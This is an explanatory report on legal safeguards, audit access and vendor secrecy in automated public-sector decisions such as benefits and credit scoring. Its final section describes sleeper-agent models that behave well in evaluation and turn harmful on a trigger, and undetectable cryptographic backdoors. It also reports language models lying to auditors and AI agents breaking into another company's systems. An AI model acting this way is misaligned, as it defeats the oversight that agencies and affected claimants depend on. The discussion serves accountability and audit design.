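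National laws fill this gap in different ways. Germany's general administrative law allows an agency to fully automate a decision only if another law permits it and officials have no discretion. The rule for social benefits is looser. An agency may automate the decision unless something about the case calls for an official, but it must consider important facts from the claimant that the automated process would miss. Mrs Hale's staircase is such a fact, although she or her daughter would have to mention it.

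Agencies can also avoid Article 22 by putting a person in the process, but under guidelines that Europe's data protection authorities adopted in 2018, that person's involvement must be more than a token gesture. The reviewer needs the authority and competence to change the decision, and should consider all the relevant data. In 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal applied similar reasoning to Uber, which had shut drivers out of its app for suspected fraud. Uber said that its staff had reviewed the cases, but the court found that their role was little more than symbolic.

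### When a score is the decision

The EU's Court of Justice went further in December 2023, in a case about SCHUFA, a German company that sells credit scores. A bank had refused a woman a loan after receiving a poor score for her. When she asked SCHUFA how it had calculated the score, it gave her only an outline. SCHUFA argued that it made no decisions, because its customers decided whom to lend to.

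The court held that producing the score was itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise, the judges reasoned, the woman could not get an explanation from either company, because the bank that refused her could not explain the score and SCHUFA, which could, would owe her nothing. They also confirmed that Article 22 is a ban in principle, so it applies even if nobody invokes it.

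This is the most important judgment on human review so far, because it means that a decision can count as automated even if an official signs it at the end. But the court did not define how strongly the official has to draw on a score for this to apply. It relied on a finding that a poor score led to refusal in almost every case, and many agencies' scores have less influence.

It is also unclear who would owe the duties when an agency buys a scoring system. The judgment closes the gap in responsibility between two companies better than it does between an agency and its vendor. SCHUFA calculated scores for its own business, so it was a controller. A vendor that scores claimants on an agency's instructions is usually a processor, which leaves the agency responsible for a score it may not be able to explain.

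### The attempt to rewrite Article 22

On 19 November 2025 the European Commission, the EU's executive, proposed rewriting Article 22 in its Digital Omnibus, a package meant to simplify the EU's digital rules. The proposal would have replaced the right not to be subject to solely automated decisions with a statement that such decisions are allowed under the same three conditions. The bigger change was to the exception for decisions "necessary" for a contract. Regulators have read that word strictly, so a lender could not rely on the exception if its staff could assess loans just as well. The Commission's recital 38, reproduced in the Council of the EU's *Presidency compromise text on Omnibus VII* (2026), would let the lender automate the decision even if a human could also make it.

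The Council, which represents the member states, at first seemed to reject this. EDRi's *The Digital Omnibus* (2026), a March statement by a network of digital-rights groups, welcomed the removal of the change to Article 22 from the Council's first draft. A narrower version of the change returned in the April draft. According to the Council of the EU's explanatory note, *Omnibus VII (Digital Omnibus)* (2026), that draft would keep the ban and its limited exceptions, but also the looser reading of "necessary" in recital 38.

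A draft that the Council of the EU (2026) circulated in May keeps the GDPR's current division of safeguards. The right to human intervention applies to decisions based on a contract or consent, while a law that authorises automated decisions must set its own safeguards. The fourth draft, in June, did not change the wording on Article 22. In the accompanying note, *Omnibus VII (Digital)* (Council of the EU, 2026), the presidency acknowledged that the lack of an impact assessment had made the whole proposal harder to examine.

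The Council agreed its negotiating position on 21 October 2026, according to Lewis Silkin's *Digital Rulebook* (2026). The Society for Computers & Law's *EU Council backs simpler data protection, cookie and cyber reporting rules* does not mention Article 22 in its summary of that position, so the June wording is the best guide to what the Council agreed on that article. Talks on a final text cannot begin until the European Parliament has its own position, and the existing Article 22 applies in the meantime.

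This argument matters little to Martin, because the exception the Council would loosen covers contracts and his claim rests on a statute. People who apply for loans or insurance have more reason to follow it.

### A duty on design

The EU's AI Act regulates the system as well as the decision. It classifies AI systems as high-risk if public authorities use them to judge whether people qualify for essential benefits and services. Article 14 requires providers to design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively. The people assigned to oversee a system must be able, "as appropriate and proportionate", to understand its limits, stay aware of automation bias, and disregard, override or reverse its output.

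Article 26 requires the organisation that uses the system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. Article 27 requires public bodies to assess the system's effects on fundamental rights before they first use it, and the assessment must cover how human oversight will work. The Act also gives people a right to an explanation of the system's role in a decision that significantly affects them.

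The Act is the only one of these laws that explicitly requires an override. A user guide that forbids assessors to change a result would be hard to reconcile with it. But the Act does not require a person to look at each claim, so a supervisor who watches hundreds of results go by might satisfy it. A recital also excludes software that only carries out rules written entirely by people. The program that adds up Mrs Hale's five scores would probably fall outside the Act, and so might Australia's rules-based aged-care algorithm, although either can do as much damage as a learned model.

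These duties do not yet apply to benefits systems. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but an amending law adopted on 29 June postponed them. *The Digital Omnibus*, a note by the law firm NautaDutilh, gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems, including those that control access to essential services, and 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as medical devices. The Act as first adopted also gave public authorities until August 2030 to make systems they already used comply, so an agency that bought its model in 2025 may have years before it must show that a person can override it.

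### Permission with safeguards

Until February 2026 the UK had the same ban as the EU. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced it with a general permission. An organisation may now make a significant decision with no meaningful human involvement if it tells the person about the decision and lets them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the result.

The old restrictions still apply when a decision relies on sensitive data, such as health data. An agency then needs either the person's explicit consent or a combination of legal grounds that includes a substantial public interest. The general permission now covers a housing claim that depends on rent and income, but it does not cover Martin's or Mrs Hale's claim, because both depend on medical facts.

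Parliament did not say how much human involvement is meaningful. The Act requires organisations to consider how far profiling produced the decision, and it lets ministers define meaningful involvement further by regulation. Under the ICO's 2026 draft guidance, entering the data or making occasional spot checks does not count. This helps identify some arrangements that fail the test, but it is still a matter of judgement whether a caseworker who reads half the file is meaningfully involved.

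The British safeguards also depend on people using them. An agency can issue 10,000 automated decisions and have an official review only those that people object to. If people objected as rarely as they seem to have done under Australia's aged-care tool, an official would review fewer than 100 of them.

Western Australia has a similar permission but sets a better boundary. Since 1 July 2026, its public bodies and their contractors have had to follow special rules when software makes a significant decision about someone or "materially assists" in making it. According to the Government of Western Australia's *Privacy and accountability in automated decision making*, software materially assists if an official relies on its recommendation, assessment or inference and this has a material bearing on the decision. An agency therefore can't avoid the rules by adding an official who simply approves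 what the software recommends. A summary can also count as material assistance.

The agency must assess the risk of harm, bias and discrimination, and do so again when it changes the process. It must tell people that it used automation, explain on request how the system works, and offer a way to ask for human intervention. The guidance does not specify that the person who intervenes must be able to change the result, which is a serious omission. The rules also cover only personal information collected since they took effect.

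### Letting a computer use judgement

Australian federal law starts instead from what counts as a decision. In 2018, in *Pintarich v Deputy Commissioner of Taxation*, a majority of the Full Federal Court held that a decision normally requires somebody to reach a conclusion in their mind. A taxpayer had received a computer-generated letter that appeared to let him off some interest. The court found that no official had decided to do so, so he still owed it. In this case, the tax office benefited from a rule that sounds like a protection for people.

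Parliament can avoid the problem by providing that a computer's decision counts as the official's, as it has in social security law and other areas. A bill before the Senate in June 2026 would extend this approach to the National Disability Insurance Scheme, which funds support for disabled people. The agency's chief executive could automate the preparation of people's plans, their payments and anything else the minister specified, including actions that require evaluative judgement. This goes much further than automating a fixed rule, because legislators usually leave evaluative judgement to officials.

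For those actions, the minister would have to be satisfied that automation was appropriate. The chief executive would have to issue a standard operating procedure and consider whether the automation was lawful, and could replace a result that was "not correct or preferable". In *Inquiry into the National Disability Insurance Scheme Amendment*, Anderson (2026) welcomed safeguards in the legislation but warned that a power to fix errors afterwards does not relieve the agency of its duty to act lawfully in the first place.

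The power also belongs to the chief executive, who can choose whether to use it. Disabled people would still need the ordinary review process, which already has problems. In 2024–25 Anderson's office finalised 1,733 complaints about the agency, of which 12%, or about 200, concerned its internal reviews.

Another part of the bill would let the agency suspend the plan of someone who did not respond after "reasonable attempts" to contact them. Anderson objected that the bill did not define this phrase. If the minister later added suspensions to the list of automated actions, a program could suspend someone's support because they did not reply, much as Robodebt and MiDAS issued demands for money when people did not reply. The suspension would at least be open to review.

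The federal government has also promised a general framework for automated decisions, as the Robodebt Royal Commission recommended, and began a public consultation on it in November 2024. Without a general framework, each Act sets its own terms, so aged care and disability support can have different rules about who may correct an automated decision.

### Disclosure, or no general rule

Australia's federal Privacy Act will provide the weakest form of protection. From 10 December 2026, organisations covered by the Act, including federal agencies, must describe in their privacy policies the kinds of significant decisions that software makes or substantially helps to make, and the kinds of personal information it uses. This duty does not entitle anyone to a notice about their own case or to a human reviewer. Journalists and researchers may find the policies useful, but someone whose claim has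 been refused will learn from them only that software may have played a part.

New Zealand has no general rule even of this kind. According to the New Zealand Law Commission's *Law Commission to review automated decision-making by government* (2026), the country has no overarching law, standards or guidance on how agencies should automate decisions lawfully. The Commission's president, Mark Hickford, said that agencies tackle the legal risks separately, so some take too many risks and others are too cautious to use helpful tools. The justice minister asked for the review in April 2026, and the Commission expected to start it around mid-year. The government has meanwhile put forward a bill to allow more automation of benefit decisions, so Parliament may settle the rules for welfare before the Commission reports.

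### Rules that governments set for themselves

Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making, first issued in 2019, binds federal departments but is an internal policy, not a statute. It covers systems that assist officials as well as those that replace them. Before using one, a department completes a questionnaire that places the system at one of four impact levels, ranging from Level I, where any effects are minor and brief, to Level IV, where they are very serious and irreversible.

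At levels I and II the system may decide alone. At levels III and IV people must intervene at set points and make the final decision. This sensibly puts reviewers where mistakes do most harm. But the department scores itself, and precautions can lower the score. In the published questionnaire, a score above 50% puts a system at level III, and a department that has taken most of the listed precautions gets a 15% reduction. A system that scored 55% would therefore drop to level II and no longer need a human to make the final decision.

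In the United States, memorandum M-25-21, which the White House budget office issued in April 2025, sets minimum practices for "high-impact" AI, including systems whose output is a principal basis for decisions with legal or similarly significant effects. Federal agencies must test the system before using it, train its operators, ensure suitable human oversight, and give people timely human review and a chance to appeal, "when appropriate". An agency's chief AI officer can waive these requirements. The memorandum replaced one from 2024 that required agencies to let people opt out in favour of a human where practicable, so a change of president was enough to remove that option. The 2025 memorandum applies only to federal agencies, so Michigan's unemployment office, which ran MiDAS, would not have had to follow it.

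| Jurisdiction | Are solely automated decisions allowed? | When must a person be available? | Is an override guaranteed? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU, GDPR | Only for a contract, under a law or with explicit consent | On request for contracts and consent; otherwise as the authorising law provides | Not in so many words, but a reviewer who cannot change the result does not count |
| EU, AI Act (benefits systems from December 2027) | The Act does not ban them | During the system's use, but not for each decision | Yes, for the people assigned to oversee it |
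| UK | Yes, with safeguards; restricted for health and other sensitive data | On request, after the decision | Not expressly |
| Australia, disability bill (as of June 2026) | Yes, including some that need judgement | No fixed point | No; the chief executive may replace a result |
| Western Australia | Yes, with safeguards | On request | Not expressly |
| New Zealand | No general rule | No general rule | No |
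| Canada, federal | Yes, at impact levels I and II | At set points and for the final decision, at levels III and IV | In effect at levels III and IV, where a person decides |
| US, federal | Yes, with minimum practices for high-impact AI | For a review or appeal, when appropriate | Not expressly |

### Thirty seconds

In the EU, Martin has a good case. Nobody can consider 40 pages of medical evidence in 30 seconds, so the official's approval looks like a token gesture, and the decision is then lawful only if a statute authorises automation and protects him. If the agency persuades a court that the official did decide, he can still cite SCHUFA and argue that she drew strongly on the model's recommendation. He would want to know how often officials depart from the model's recommendations. Agreement 98% of the time would be decent evidence of the model's influence.

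The time alone doesn't prove that review was meaningless. If the model had refused Martin because his income was £20,000 and the legal limit was £16,000, an official could check both figures in thirty seconds and have nothing left to consider.

In the UK, the new safeguards don't apply if the official's involvement was meaningful, so Martin would have to show that it wasn't to get human intervention under them. This gives the agency a strong reason to insist that the official considered his file properly. He can still ask for a reconsideration and then appeal to a tribunal, which will look at the claim afresh. For most claimants that will be the more useful route, though it may take many months.

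If a public body in Western Australia had refused him in this way, the rules would apply even though an official spent thirty seconds on the case, because the official relied on a recommendation. He would get a notice, an explanation if he asked, and a way to request human intervention. But the guidance would not stop the next official from spending only thirty seconds on the case too.

In Canada, the requirement depends on the level the questionnaire assigns. The model could have refused the applicant on its own at level II, but at level III a person has to make the final decision, as one officially did here. A US federal agency would probably have to treat the model as high-impact and offer the applicant a human review, which the disability system's appeals already provide. The US Constitution gives people more protection when a benefit is ended than when it is refused. Since *Goldberg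 v Kelly* (1970), states have had to offer a hearing before cutting off someone's welfare payments.

Ordinary administrative law may set a stricter standard for the official than any of the rules about automation. In *Carrascalao* (2017), which involved no computer recommendation, Australia's Full Federal Court set aside a minister's decisions to cancel two men's visas. He had spent at most 43 minutes on the two cases together, which came with hundreds of pages of documents, and the judges concluded that this was too little time for the active thought the law required. On that reasoning, the official's thirty seconds on Martin's medical evidence would be very difficult to defend, unless Parliament had already provided that a program could make the decision without her.

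All these arguments depend on proving that the review took thirty seconds. The system's logs record the time, but Martin's letter shows only the official's name. The GDPR entitles him to meaningful information about the decision's logic, subject to disputes over trade secrets, but only if the decision counts as automated, and he needs the logs to prove that it does.

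## What can officials and courts see of a system that a vendor owns?

The agency that refused Martin Reid can check its logs to see how long its official spent on his file. But if the agency bought the model that recommended the refusal from a vendor, it may know little more than Martin does about how the model works. A judge who asks how it works may then learn only what the vendor has told the agency.

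### Four levels of access

If a company owns the program that gave Mrs Hale five hours of care and has never shown the agency the scoring table, what an auditor can learn depends on what the company agrees to share.

| What the auditor gets | What she can find out | What she still can't tell |
|---|---|---|
| Documents only, such as the manual and the form | The form has no question about stairs | Whether the program does what the manual describes |
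| Inputs and outputs | Which scores bring five hours and which bring ten | Why the designers chose those points, and what happens in cases she didn't try |
| Code, weights and training data | The exact rule or, for a learned model, the past awards it copied | Which version decided last year's claims, and which faults the company already knew about |
| The vendor's test records and change logs | Which errors the company found, when it found them and what it changed | Errors that nobody looked for or wrote down |

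*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) calls access to inputs and outputs "black-box" and full access to a model's inner workings "white-box". It adds "outside-the-box" access, which covers documents, source code, training data and the developer's own test results. An agency that runs a vendor's model usually has access somewhere between black-box and white-box, which *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026) classes as "grey-box". The agency can see its logs and the instructions it gave the model, but not the weights or the training data. Martin's agency could therefore reconstruct the model's input and output on the day it refused him without learning why the model produced that output.

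### How much can an auditor learn from outside?

Mrs Hale's program would be easy to audit from outside. Five needs, each scored from 0 to 3, allow 4⁵ or 1,024 combinations, so an auditor could enter all of them and reconstruct the whole table without seeing the code. But a form with 40 yes-or-no questions allows about 1.1 trillion combinations, which would take a computer 35 years to test at 1,000 a second, so the auditor has to choose her cases. If she tries 3,000 of last year's claims at random and finds every award right, she can be 95% confident that the program gets fewer than about 1 in 1,000 such claims wrong, but she learns almost nothing about any kind of claimant missing from the sample.

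Casper and colleagues give this as one reason why a rigorous audit needs more than outputs. They add that an auditor who sees only outputs can't study the parts of a system separately, so she can't tell whether a bad answer came from the model or from a filter in front of it. A developer who knows the test questions can also correct those answers without fixing the fault. With the weights, an auditor can calculate which small change to a claim would move the result most, and find rare failures that guesswork would miss. With the training data, she might see that officials had been giving too little to people with dangerous stairs. Casper and colleagues accept that nobody can yet fully explain how a large model works inside, so the weights would help her search but wouldn't answer every question.

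Outputs show what a system actually does, even if its manual describes something else. For this reason, *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues that black-box access should be the minimum for any audit.

In *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (November 2026), Goyal, Cen and Ho tested how much auditors gain from deeper access to a model. They trained neural networks to act as auditors, and varied how much of the model each auditor could see, how many questions it could ask and how large the auditor was. To measure how differently a model treated two groups, the auditors mainly needed to ask more questions. For the larger auditors, doing so cut the average error in the estimated gap by 0.04 to 0.10 on a scale from 0 to 1, while seeing the model's internal layers cut it by only 0.01 to 0.03.

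Access mattered far more when a dishonest developer reported the model's answer to a different case. Auditors who saw only the final yes or no had an AUC of 0.5, the same as a coin toss, however many questions they asked. Access to the raw score and the internal layers raised this by about 0.19. When language models lied, auditors did slightly better with 100 conversations and one internal layer than with 3,000 conversations and no internal layer. But when the models told a new type of lie, even the best-equipped auditors' average score fell from 0.99 to 0.67, and more access sometimes made the results worse.

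The first two experiments used small artificial models with five inputs, so the pattern probably carries over to a benefits system, but the figures don't. An agency that wants to know whether a program treats widows worse than widowers should ask for plenty of test cases before it fights for access to the weights. If it suspects that the vendor is tampering with the answers, outputs won't be enough to tell. The title of Casper and colleagues' paper is therefore right about some audits and too strong about others. They criticise Google for claiming in 2021, while it lobbied over the EU's AI Act, that there would always be better ways to verify a system's performance than direct access to source code. Google's claim was reasonable for audits that measure a gap between groups.

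Outsiders rarely get to choose how much access they have to a vendor's system. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) describes outside access to the leading companies' models as often limited to outputs and dependent on the developer's discretion. Competition is making companies more secretive, according to *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* (2026), though some publish their models' weights. Access may stay limited even after a serious incident. After OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company, in July 2026, three researchers carried out the only outside investigation. Goyal and colleagues report that they had six days to investigate seven agreed questions, could not query the main model involved, and had to let OpenAI remove non-public information from their report. A county benefits office is unlikely to get better access just by asking.

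### Why vendors keep systems secret

Vendors have respectable reasons for secrecy. EU law protects information as a trade secret if it has commercial value because it is secret and its owner has taken reasonable steps to keep it so. A scoring method fits this definition well. Mrs Hale's table is short, and a company that had spent years working out the points could lose its investment to any rival who read them. Simple Justice's *Shifting Sentencing Blame* (2017) quotes Northpointe, which sold a risk score to American courts, as saying that the algorithms were the key to its product.

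Attackers can also use code to find a system's weaknesses, and training data may contain people's medical records. Goyal and colleagues note that outsiders have copied models and extracted training data even through ordinary queries. People can also game a system if they know its rules. If a tax office published the size of deduction that triggers an inspection, dishonest taxpayers would claim slightly less. This risk is smaller when a system relies on information that is hard to fake. Mrs Hale can't change her date of birth, for example, and an assessor watches her walk.

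These are good reasons not to publish the code, but much weaker reasons to hide it from the agency's own auditor, who can sign a confidentiality agreement as a financial auditor does. Casper and colleagues suggest letting auditors work in a secure room at the developer's offices, or run tests remotely without being able to copy the model. A small company with 50 public clients couldn't host 50 separate audits, but the clients could share one.

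Sometimes officials cannot inspect a vendor's system because their agency never asked for the right to do so. Open Rights Group's *Tech Giants and Giant slayers* (2026), a report by a British digital-rights campaign, opens with an example from Lord Clement-Jones. Scottish police discovered that Microsoft's support arrangements sent their data through more than a hundred countries. When someone asked the company why it wouldn't guarantee to keep the data under British control, it replied that "no one else had asked". That dispute was about the location of data, but an agency can just as easily forget to ask for inspection rights. After the agency signs the contract, the vendor has little reason to grant them.

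### Secret scores in American courts

Eric Loomis pleaded guilty in Wisconsin to fleeing a police officer and driving a car without its owner's consent. Prosecutors said he had also been the driver in a drive-by shooting, which he denied. His sentencing report included scores from Northpointe's COMPAS program that put him at high risk of reoffending. The judge mentioned the scores when he ruled out probation. Loomis objected that he could not challenge the scores when Northpointe would not disclose how COMPAS weighed the facts.

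In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court upheld the sentence. It held that judges could consider the score as long as it did not determine the outcome and other factors independently supported their decision. The court also reasoned that Loomis had been able to check the 21 questions and answers listed in his report. It required future reports to warn judges that the method was secret, that nobody had yet validated it on Wisconsin's population, that some studies had raised concerns about racial bias, and that such tools need constant monitoring.

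This is unconvincing, because checking the answers would reveal a wrong number of arrests but not a bad formula, just as Mrs Hale's assessor can correct a score but not the table. The two sides disagreed about how COMPAS used a person's sex. Loomis thought it counted being male as a risk, while the state thought it compared men with other men. The court approved the use of sex as a way to promote accuracy without finding out which side was right. The Wisconsin Supreme Court also refused to let Northpointe file a brief, although one judge would have accepted it. The warnings tell a judge to be careful but not how far to discount the score. The US Supreme Court declined to hear the case in 2017.

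Houston's school district paid the software company SAS to calculate how much each teacher had improved pupils' test results, and treated low scores as grounds for dismissal. In its *Amended Summary Judgment Opinion* (2017), the US District Court for the Southern District of Texas recorded that SAS kept its code from both the district and the teachers. The district had never checked the scores or hired anyone to do so. The teachers' expert saw far more of the code than a teacher could, but still failed to reproduce the scores. To correct a mistake in one teacher's score, the district would have to pay SAS to rerun the analysis for everyone, which might change other teachers' scores.

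The judge, Stephen Smith, compared the teachers to air traffic controllers who had lost their jobs over drug tests and whose samples had been destroyed. A court had ruled that the controllers were entitled to test the samples themselves. Smith allowed the teachers' claim of unfair procedure to proceed because they had no meaningful way to make sure SAS had calculated their scores correctly. He rejected their claims that the scores were irrational or too vague, because the constitution lets governments use "blunt tools".

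Smith's remedy was to overturn the policy that relied on the trade secret and leave the secret itself alone. This is a better answer than Wisconsin's, because the agency that chose a secret product bears the consequences of the secrecy. The case settled. According to the American Federation of Teachers, whose Houston branch had sued, the settlement stopped the district from dismissing teachers over these scores, because no contractor was willing or able to meet the court's standard. Smith was a trial judge ruling before a trial, so other courts need not follow him. But in 2021 a New Jersey appeals court went further in *State v. Pickett*, a murder case. It ordered the maker of TrueAllele, a program that analyses mixed DNA samples, to let defence experts study the source code under a confidentiality order.

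### Explanations and source code in Europe

An Austrian phone company refused a woman a contract costing €10 a month because an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet, a credit-rating company, had found her a poor risk. When she asked how it had reached that result, Dun & Bradstreet sent her information that showed her credit to be very good. The Vienna court that heard her case suspected that the explanation was untrue. Its expert thought she needed the formula, the values assigned to her, and a list of other people's scores over a year to check them against.

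In February 2025 the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025) that people subject to a solely automated decision have a right to an explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to their data. The explanation must be concise and easy to understand, so a complex formula or a description of every step is not enough. If the company claims a trade secret, a court or data protection authority can obtain the protected information and balance the interests itself, as the law firm Stibbe explains in *CJEU confirms "right of explanation"*. An Austrian law had allowed trade secrets to defeat such requests as a general rule, and the court found this contrary to EU law, according to datenschutz notizen, a German data-protection site.

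For Martin, a good explanation would be more useful than code. If he learned that the model had ignored a hospital letter, he would know what to say in his appeal. But he couldn't tell whether the explanation was true, and the woman in Vienna had good reason to doubt hers. Under the judgment, a judge or regulator checks the explanation, often with an expert's help. The judgment also assumes that whoever owes the explanation can give one, but an agency that bought its model must first get the explanation from the vendor.

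In September 2025, Spain's Supreme Court ordered the release of the source code of BOSCO, a government program that checks who qualifies for a discount on electricity bills. Civio, a Spanish foundation that campaigns for open government, had asked for the code in 2018 after finding that the program was refusing some people who qualified. The ministry refused, and two lower courts accepted its arguments about intellectual property and security. The Supreme Court overruled them. It treated access to the code as part of the public's right to know how the state applies the law, and thought that outside scrutiny could help expose weaknesses in the program's security.

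The ruling matters a great deal for programs like Mrs Hale's, whose rules an outsider can read line by line. But the Spanish state owned BOSCO, so disclosure threatened no company's business. A vendor would argue that disclosing its code would harm its business, and the court did not have to address that argument.

Judges have become less willing to accept "it's proprietary" as a sufficient reason for secrecy. In *Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin court required a list of warnings, while later rulings required a change of policy, an inspection, an explanation or disclosure of the code. The trend isn't uniform, because these courts applied different laws and *Loomis* still stands in Wisconsin. The rulings all help people outside the agency, but none gives officials a right to inspect what they have bought.

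### The Post Office and Horizon

In 1999 Britain's state-owned Post Office began installing Horizon, an accounting system supplied by the Japanese company Fujitsu. Self-employed sub-postmasters ran most of the branches, and the Post Office made them cover shortfalls in their accounts. If Horizon showed that a branch should hold £24,000 and the sub-postmaster counted £20,000, she could recount the cash but couldn't see whether Horizon had recorded a £4,000 deposit twice.

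Fujitsu held the full record of transactions. The Post Office could ask for extracts, but its contract included only a limited number of free requests each year. Fujitsu's engineers also kept a Known Error Log of faults they had found. They could alter branch accounts remotely, though the Post Office denied for years that anyone could. The Post Office relied on Fujitsu's assurances that the system was sound and repeated them to sub-postmasters, journalists and courts.

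Between 1999 and 2015, courts convicted more than 900 people of theft, fraud or false accounting in cases that relied on Horizon's figures. The Post Office brought about 700 of those prosecutions. A Fujitsu engineer gave evidence for the prosecution in several cases, including the trial of Seema Misra, who was pregnant when she went to prison in 2010. In 2013 a barrister advised the Post Office that the engineer had known about bugs and failed to tell the courts. The Post Office stopped using him as a witness, but most of the people it had already prosecuted did not learn why until years later. Wyn Williams, who chairs the public inquiry, reported in July 2025 that at least 13 people may have killed themselves because of the scandal.

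The law made it hard for defendants to question the system. Until 1999, prosecutors in England and Wales who relied on a computer record had to show that the computer had been working properly. Parliament repealed that rule on the advice of the Law Commission, which thought it burdensome. Courts then presumed that a computer was working unless there was evidence that it wasn't. A sub-postmaster therefore needed evidence of a fault, but that evidence was in Fujitsu's log, and she couldn't ask for the right entry because she didn't know the log existed.

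Led by Alan Bates, 555 sub-postmasters sued the Post Office together. The Post Office resisted handing over the Known Error Log and dismissed its importance, but the log and related records became central to the case. In December 2019 Justice Peter Fraser found that the original Horizon had not been remotely robust, and that bugs could and did cause false shortfalls. Access to records that Fujitsu had written for its own engineers helped the claimants more than any description of how the system was supposed to work.

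The Court of Appeal quashed 39 convictions in April 2021. In 2024, Parliament overturned hundreds more by statute, and the Scottish Parliament passed a similar law. The Ministry of Justice asked for evidence on reforming the presumption in January 2025 but had not replaced it by the end of that year. Returning to the old rule would mean proving that every text message and till receipt is reliable. A narrower rule might work better, requiring prosecutors to disclose the error log whenever their case depends on what a program calculated.

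### Secrecy, incentives and lost expertise

If Fujitsu had sent its error log to the Post Office in 2001, somebody there would still have had to understand it and want to act on it. The Post Office kept the money that sub-postmasters paid to cover shortfalls, and admitting that Horizon was unreliable would have cast doubt on its earlier prosecutions. Secrecy, bad incentives and a lack of expertise are separate faults, so an agency that fixes one may still have the others.

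Two eligibility systems that the consulting firm Deloitte built for American states show that secrecy may matter little. In December 2022, Robert Austin and his young daughter were living in his car in El Paso, Texas. They qualified for food stamps, emergency cash and health cover for the girl through Medicaid, the public insurance for people on low incomes, but the state turned them down. Lawyers later blamed the automated system, which had wrongly refused thousands of people, according to The Contrarian's *The Algorithm Said No*. This is an opinion article, but a federal court has made detailed findings about a similar system in Tennessee. In August 2024 Judge Waverly Crenshaw ruled that the state's Medicaid program had broken the law. The judge found that its system had failed to load the right data, put people in the wrong households and reached wrong decisions about who qualified.

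The rules for Medicaid are public, so an official with a family's papers could have worked out the right answer without seeing Deloitte's code. The states needed staff who could run realistic test families through the software before it went live and get faults corrected quickly afterwards. A vendor that charges for every correction has no financial reason to get the system right the first time.

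Incentives are the main concern with WISeR, a pilot in Medicare, the US health insurance program for older people. Since 1 January 2026, contractors in six states have used AI to help screen certain treatments before they are given or before Medicare pays for them. The Contrarian objects that the contractors earn a share of the savings from their denials. Publishing the AI's code would not change this incentive. If the share were 10%, for example, a contractor would earn $800 for refusing an $8,000 operation and nothing for approving it.

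Medicare has a reasonable case for the pilot. Doctors normally earn more by doing more, and the pilot covers treatments that Medicare considers prone to waste or fraud. It requires a licensed clinician to make any refusal, and adjusts the contractors' pay according to the quality of their work. But the contractor supplies the clinician, so the person reviewing the machine's output works for a company that profits when she refuses treatment. A flat fee per case would remove that pressure. Failing that, Medicare could have independent doctors re-examine a random sample of refusals and make the contractor pay for each one they overturn.

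Expertise may be the hardest of the three to restore, because an agency can't obtain it by winning a lawsuit or changing a fee. *Parallel Audit on AI* (2026), by EUROSAI, the organisation of Europe's national audit offices, compared 12 countries. All of them relied on outside providers for their computing infrastructure and reported a shortage of AI experts. The auditors warned that governments which fail to keep their key specialists may come to depend on suppliers even more. Without those specialists, an agency might win the right to read all the code in Mrs Hale's program and still need the vendor to explain it.

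## Could a supplied system contain hidden behaviour, and would a government find it?

An agency with the right to inspect a system still has to know whose work it is inspecting. The agency that refused Martin Reid has a contract with a software company in his own country. Suppose that company licensed its product's language model from a smaller firm, because building one can cost many millions, and then trained it further on past claims. The smaller firm had made the model by adapting an open-weight one to read medical letters. A company abroad had trained that open-weight model on web text and on answers from a rival's model.

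An unknown vendor is a direct or indirect supplier whose identity, ownership or methods the agency does not know. Martin's agency has three: the firm that adapted the model, the company abroad and the rival. Each could have changed how the model treats a claim, by accident or on purpose, and so could a stranger whose web pages ended up in the training data.

Real models have similar histories. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released several small models that it had made by training Meta's Llama and Alibaba's Qwen on answers from its own R1 model. A contractor using one of the Llama versions could truthfully describe its product as "based on Llama" without mentioning DeepSeek.

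An agency that runs a model on its own computers can check that nobody has swapped the file by calculating a checksum, a short code derived from the file, and comparing it with the one the model's maker published. But a matching checksum doesn't show how the maker trained the model. Darapaneni and colleagues write about a "provenance gap" in large models, and an agency cannot close it if the maker withholds the training data. If the model runs on the vendor's computers, the agency has no file to check.

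### What testing can and cannot find

The agency can still test the system it bought. If the system fails on a share p of claims, the chance that it passes all n tests on randomly chosen claims is (1 − p)ⁿ, which is about 5% when p is 3/n. So if the system passes 10,000 such tests without a failure, the agency can be 95% confident that it fails on fewer than about 3 claims in 10,000.

| Share of claims that show the fault | Chance that 10,000 random tests reveal it | Tests needed for a 95% chance |
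|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | Almost 100% | 300 |
| 1 in 1,000 | Over 99.9% | 3,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 63% | 30,000 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 10% | 300,000 |
| 1 in a million | 1% | 3 million |

Testing is therefore a good way to find common faults but hopeless for very rare ones. Somebody must also work out the right answer to each test. At half an hour per claim, 3 million answers would take about 900 officials a full year.

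A backdoor is hidden behaviour that someone has placed in a system and that appears only when the system receives a particular input, called the trigger. Anyone who knows the trigger can use it as often as they like. By contrast, an accidental fault that affects one claim in a million hardly matters to an agency that decides 10,000 claims a year, because it would come up about once a century.

The arithmetic also holds only if future claims resemble the tests. A trigger can be as ordinary as the date. *Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors* (2026) describes earlier experiments in which researchers trained "sleeper agent" models to be helpful during evaluation and to turn harmful when, for example, the year in their instructions changed. A model whose behaviour changed only in 2027 could pass a million tests dated 2026. Volkswagen's diesel cars similarly had software that recognised the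 official emissions test and cut pollution during it. Researchers exposed the difference by measuring the cars' exhaust on ordinary roads.

### How well a backdoor can hide

A dishonest vendor has the best chance of hiding behaviour in a system. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) describes a hypothetical bank that pays an outside company to train a program for approving loans. The program does well on the bank's tests, but the company can sell any customer instructions for changing a few insignificant digits of an application so that the program always approves it.

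The proof uses digital signatures, which are codes that only the holder of a secret key can produce but that a program can check. If standard cryptography is sound, a bank that can only submit applications has no practical way to find even one whose result the backdoor changes. Further training may not remove the backdoor. Adding a little random noise to each application can help, but only if the bank knows the rough size of the secret alterations that trigger it.

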